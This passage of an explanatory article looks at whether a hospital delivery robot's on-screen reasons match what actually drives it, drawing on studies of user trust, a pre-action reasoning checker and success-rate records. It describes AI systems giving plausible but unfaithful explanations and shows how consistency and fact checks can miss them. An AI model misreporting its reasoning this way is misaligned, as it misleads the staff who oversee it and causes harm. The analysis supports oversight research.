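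Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). People who already agreed may have read the reasoning less carefully, or people who found a mistake may have turned against the verdict, and the study can't separate these explanations. Everyone answered the question about errors first, which probably made them more suspicious than a nurse glancing at a screen would be.

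The confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with cautious wording. It hardly affected trust or agreement. These averages seem to include the error-free explanations, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. But the drop was largest for missing steps, where readers had the least evidence to judge by.

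Park and colleagues tested mistakes that a careful reader could in principle find, so reading more carefully would have helped many of the 800 participants. An unfaithful explanation may contain no such mistake. "Bed in the way" is true, relevant and consistent with the detour even if the robot was reacting to the lights, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help the nurse.

### Checking the reasoning before the robot moves

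Software could check a robot's reasoning before the robot acts on it. Temel's *CT-SAFR*, a conference paper from May 2026 that appeared online in September, proposes four stages:

1. A program checks the reasoning for circular arguments, unsupported statements and steps that don't follow.
2. A separate set of fixed rules checks the planned action against physical limits. For example, the robot has to stay more than 1.5 metres from an active worker.
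3. The software compares the reasoning with known facts and has the language model work through the problem five times. If all five attempts lead to the same action, the robot goes ahead. If only three do, it acts more cautiously, and if no more than two do, it asks a person.
4. A display gives the operator a summary, with warnings and a confidence level.

Temel tested the system on a simulated warehouse robot that planned with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. The tests covered 500 scenarios and 1,000 simulated hours. Unsafe outputs fell from 18.3% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 91.2% to 94.7%. The physical rules alone cut unsafe outputs to 9.3%, and they would work just as well if the written reasoning did not match the reasoning the robot used. In 50 scenarios that needed a person to step in, operators responded in 4.7 seconds on average instead of 12.3.

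The paper's tests don't fully support its claims about faithfulness. Temel reports that the third stage caught 94.2% of "hallucinations", or false statements, and treats this as the main measure of how well the system identifies unfaithful reasoning. But an explanation can be unfaithful without containing a false statement. The hospital robot's text, for example, would pass because the bed is in the way. Five attempts might also agree because the same hidden factor influenced all of them. Temel did not remove a cited cause or swap the text to see whether the action changed.

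The tests also didn't include a physical robot or an outdoor setting, although the paper suggests how the system could be adapted for delivery robots on pavements. Temel is the sole author and has applied for a patent on the design, so an independent test would be useful. Until then, the results support checking a robot's plans before it moves, especially against physical rules that don't rely on its explanation, but they don't show that the robot used the reasons on the operator's display.

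### Learning the wrong rule

Repeated experience ought to expose a false explanation eventually. Whether it does depends on what the nurse happens to see.

Suppose the robot's network has learned to turn away from large white objects, because nearly every bed in its training images had white sheets. The robot displays "Bed in the way". The beds on the nurse's ward also have white sheets, so the robot takes the detour every time she expects it to. After 40 successful encounters, the tally model of trust puts her trust at 42 / 44 = 0.95, up from 0.50 at the start.

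Both rules, "avoid beds" and "avoid large white things", fit all 40 detours, so the encounters gave her no evidence about which was right, but the screen showed "avoid beds" every time. Before the forty-first encounter, somebody stripped the bed and left a dark mattress. The robot had been avoiding large white things, so it tried to squeeze past. She didn't look up, because she had learned from the screen that it avoided beds.

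A nurse without the screen might also have guessed that the robot avoids beds, but she would have known it was a guess and might have watched more closely when the bed looked different. The unfaithful reason did harm by removing that doubt. The nurse who saw it was more confident in her prediction but no more accurate in the one case where the two rules differ.

She may not notice her mistake after the collision either. One failure lowers her trust only to 42 / 46 = 0.91, and the robot can also write a sensible reason for this action, such as "Gap wide enough to pass". She might conclude that it misjudged the width. If the hospital then fitted a better distance sensor, the robot would still fail to avoid dark beds.

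This argument needs to be tested experimentally. Researchers could have two groups watch the same simulated robot 20 times. One group would see reasons that name what the robot really responds to, and the other would see equally sensible but false reasons. Both sets of reasons would fit everything the robot did in those 20 runs. Participants would then predict what the robot would do in a new situation where the two explanations lead to different actions. If the argument is right, trust would rise equally fast in both groups, but only the group given false reasons would be confidently wrong. Park and colleagues' single-item design can't show this because nobody saw the model twice.

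### A record instead of a reason

A hospital could show staff how often the robot has succeeded instead of why it acts. A success rate can't misrepresent the robot's reasoning because it measures only outcomes.

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (February 2026), Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues examined how people without a background in robotics use such records. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks for a robot arm, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Depending on the task, they saw some, all or none of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, and a way it had failed at that similar task. They then watched a real video of the robot succeeding or failing.

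People were more comfortable with the robot when its success rate was higher. Descriptions of failures didn't make them more comfortable, but 63% found estimated failures useful and 71% found past failures on similar tasks useful. For success rates, 79% found the estimates useful and 84% found the rates on similar tasks useful. Another 14 people watched a physical arm put soup cans on a shelf, and most also found all four kinds of information useful. Some wanted to know what a failure could damage, and one was thinking of a ceramic tile floor.

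It's less clear that the records helped people predict what the robot would do. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded on about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always expected success would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is a little unfair because participants never made yes-or-no predictions. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred them from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as expecting failure.

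The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot's would be, because Sheidlower and colleagues presented actual success rates as the robot's own estimates. A robot that had never tried a task would have to estimate its chances some other way, and could be wrong. When participants were most confident, the average success rate was only about 76%, which hints at overtrust. The researchers left open whether people's trust becomes well calibrated as they see a robot repeat a task.

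A record also covers only the situations included in it. If the hospital robot has passed 58 of 60 beds with white sheets safely but only two of six stripped beds, its overall record is 60 out of 66, or 91%. That figure would falsely reassure the nurse about the stripped bed. Listing the two kinds of bed separately would warn her, but someone would first have to suspect that the sheets mattered. A short record can also overstate a robot's reliability. A robot that fails 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 40 deliveries without a failure.

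Sheidlower and colleagues didn't compare records with written reasoning, so their study can't show which leads to better calibrated trust. The two are useful in different situations. A nurse deciding whether to send routine samples can use the robot's success rate for similar deliveries and a list of its known failures. If the record doesn't cover her situation, she needs to know what the robot responds to, which she can learn only from a faithful explanation.

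The hospital could also keep a record of the robot's explanations and test them. Each month, and after every software update, a technician could remove the objects the robot cites and count how often its action changes. If the screen said "Bed in the way" and the robot stopped taking the detour in 18 of 20 tests with the bed removed, staff would have some grounds for believing the message. If it stopped in only three, the hospital should take the message off the screen, even if the nurses liked it.
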